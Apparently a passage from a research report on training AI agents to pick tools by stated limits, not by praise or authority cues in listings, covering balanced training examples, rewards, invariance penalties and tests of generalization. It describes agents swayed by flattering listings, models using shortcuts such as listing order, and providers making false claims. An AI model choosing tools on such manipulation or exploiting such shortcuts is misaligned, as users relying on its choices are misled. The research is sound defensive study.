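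The request should vary too. If the video were only 30 MB, both tools could handle it, and every row should become a tie. Without such examples, the model might learn to choose the larger number. Some examples should also mix megabytes and gigabytes, because Wang found the most errors in a task that mixed them. The order of the tools should be random and the listings equally long, so the model can't use either as a shortcut.

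Developers could also train the agent without a reward model, because a program can compare the file size with the limit and give the agent a point for choosing a suitable tool. This wouldn't solve the problem of ties, because if both choices earn a point, the reward doesn't discourage the agent from favoring the praised tool.

A method from *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) could help with ties. It compares a model's probabilities for the next word under two prompts that differ only in demographic wording. For tool choices, the prompts could differ only in which listing contains the praise, and training could penalize any difference in the agent's probability of choosing each tool.

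Training an agent to ignore praise would cost it little, because praise is at best a weak clue to quality.

### Facts that no one has checked

This kind of training relies on the stated facts being true. It could give providers more reason to make false claims, as could moving limits into separate fields.

Specific details can mislead some judges. In JudgeBiasBench, details such as numbers and technical terms in the worse answer overturned 45.5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts, but only 1.7% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. To teach agents to treat details carefully, the training examples could state where each fact came from. A limit the registry has tested should count for more than one only the provider has stated, and a limit that failed the test should count for nothing. This would help only if registries tested the limits and providers couldn't fake the test label.

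A program can check a file limit, but it can't check some important qualities, such as whether headphones are comfortable or a writing tool has good taste. An expert's recommendation may be the best available evidence of these qualities, and an agent trained to ignore every authority cue would discard it. Someone therefore has to decide which cues are relevant. Crome uses a language model to decide, and that model may have the same preferences that the training is supposed to remove.

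### Whether the training works on new wording

Providers can change their wording after an agent has been trained, so the agent has to do more than recognize familiar phrases. Zhou and colleagues trained and tested on the same 12 kinds of bias, so their results don't show whether an agent would do this. Yin and colleagues tested a bias detector on kinds of bias it hadn't been trained on, and the results were mixed.

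Fein and colleagues built their correction for hedging from a single hedging sentence, but it seems to affect other hedges too. They used it on the varied answers in RewardBench2, and where the original and corrected models disagreed, GPT-5.1 rated the answers that the corrected model preferred as more uncertain. This result is not evidence that the correction would also affect praise.

Researchers could use Wang's four kinds of praise to test whether training carries over to new cues. They could train an agent with superlatives and claims of popularity, then test it with expert endorsements and promises of good outcomes. They should also test it on new limits, such as the number of email recipients, with praise on the suitable tool in half of the trials. They could train a second agent on the same number of ordinary examples without praise to separate the effect of the paired changes from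 that of extra practice.
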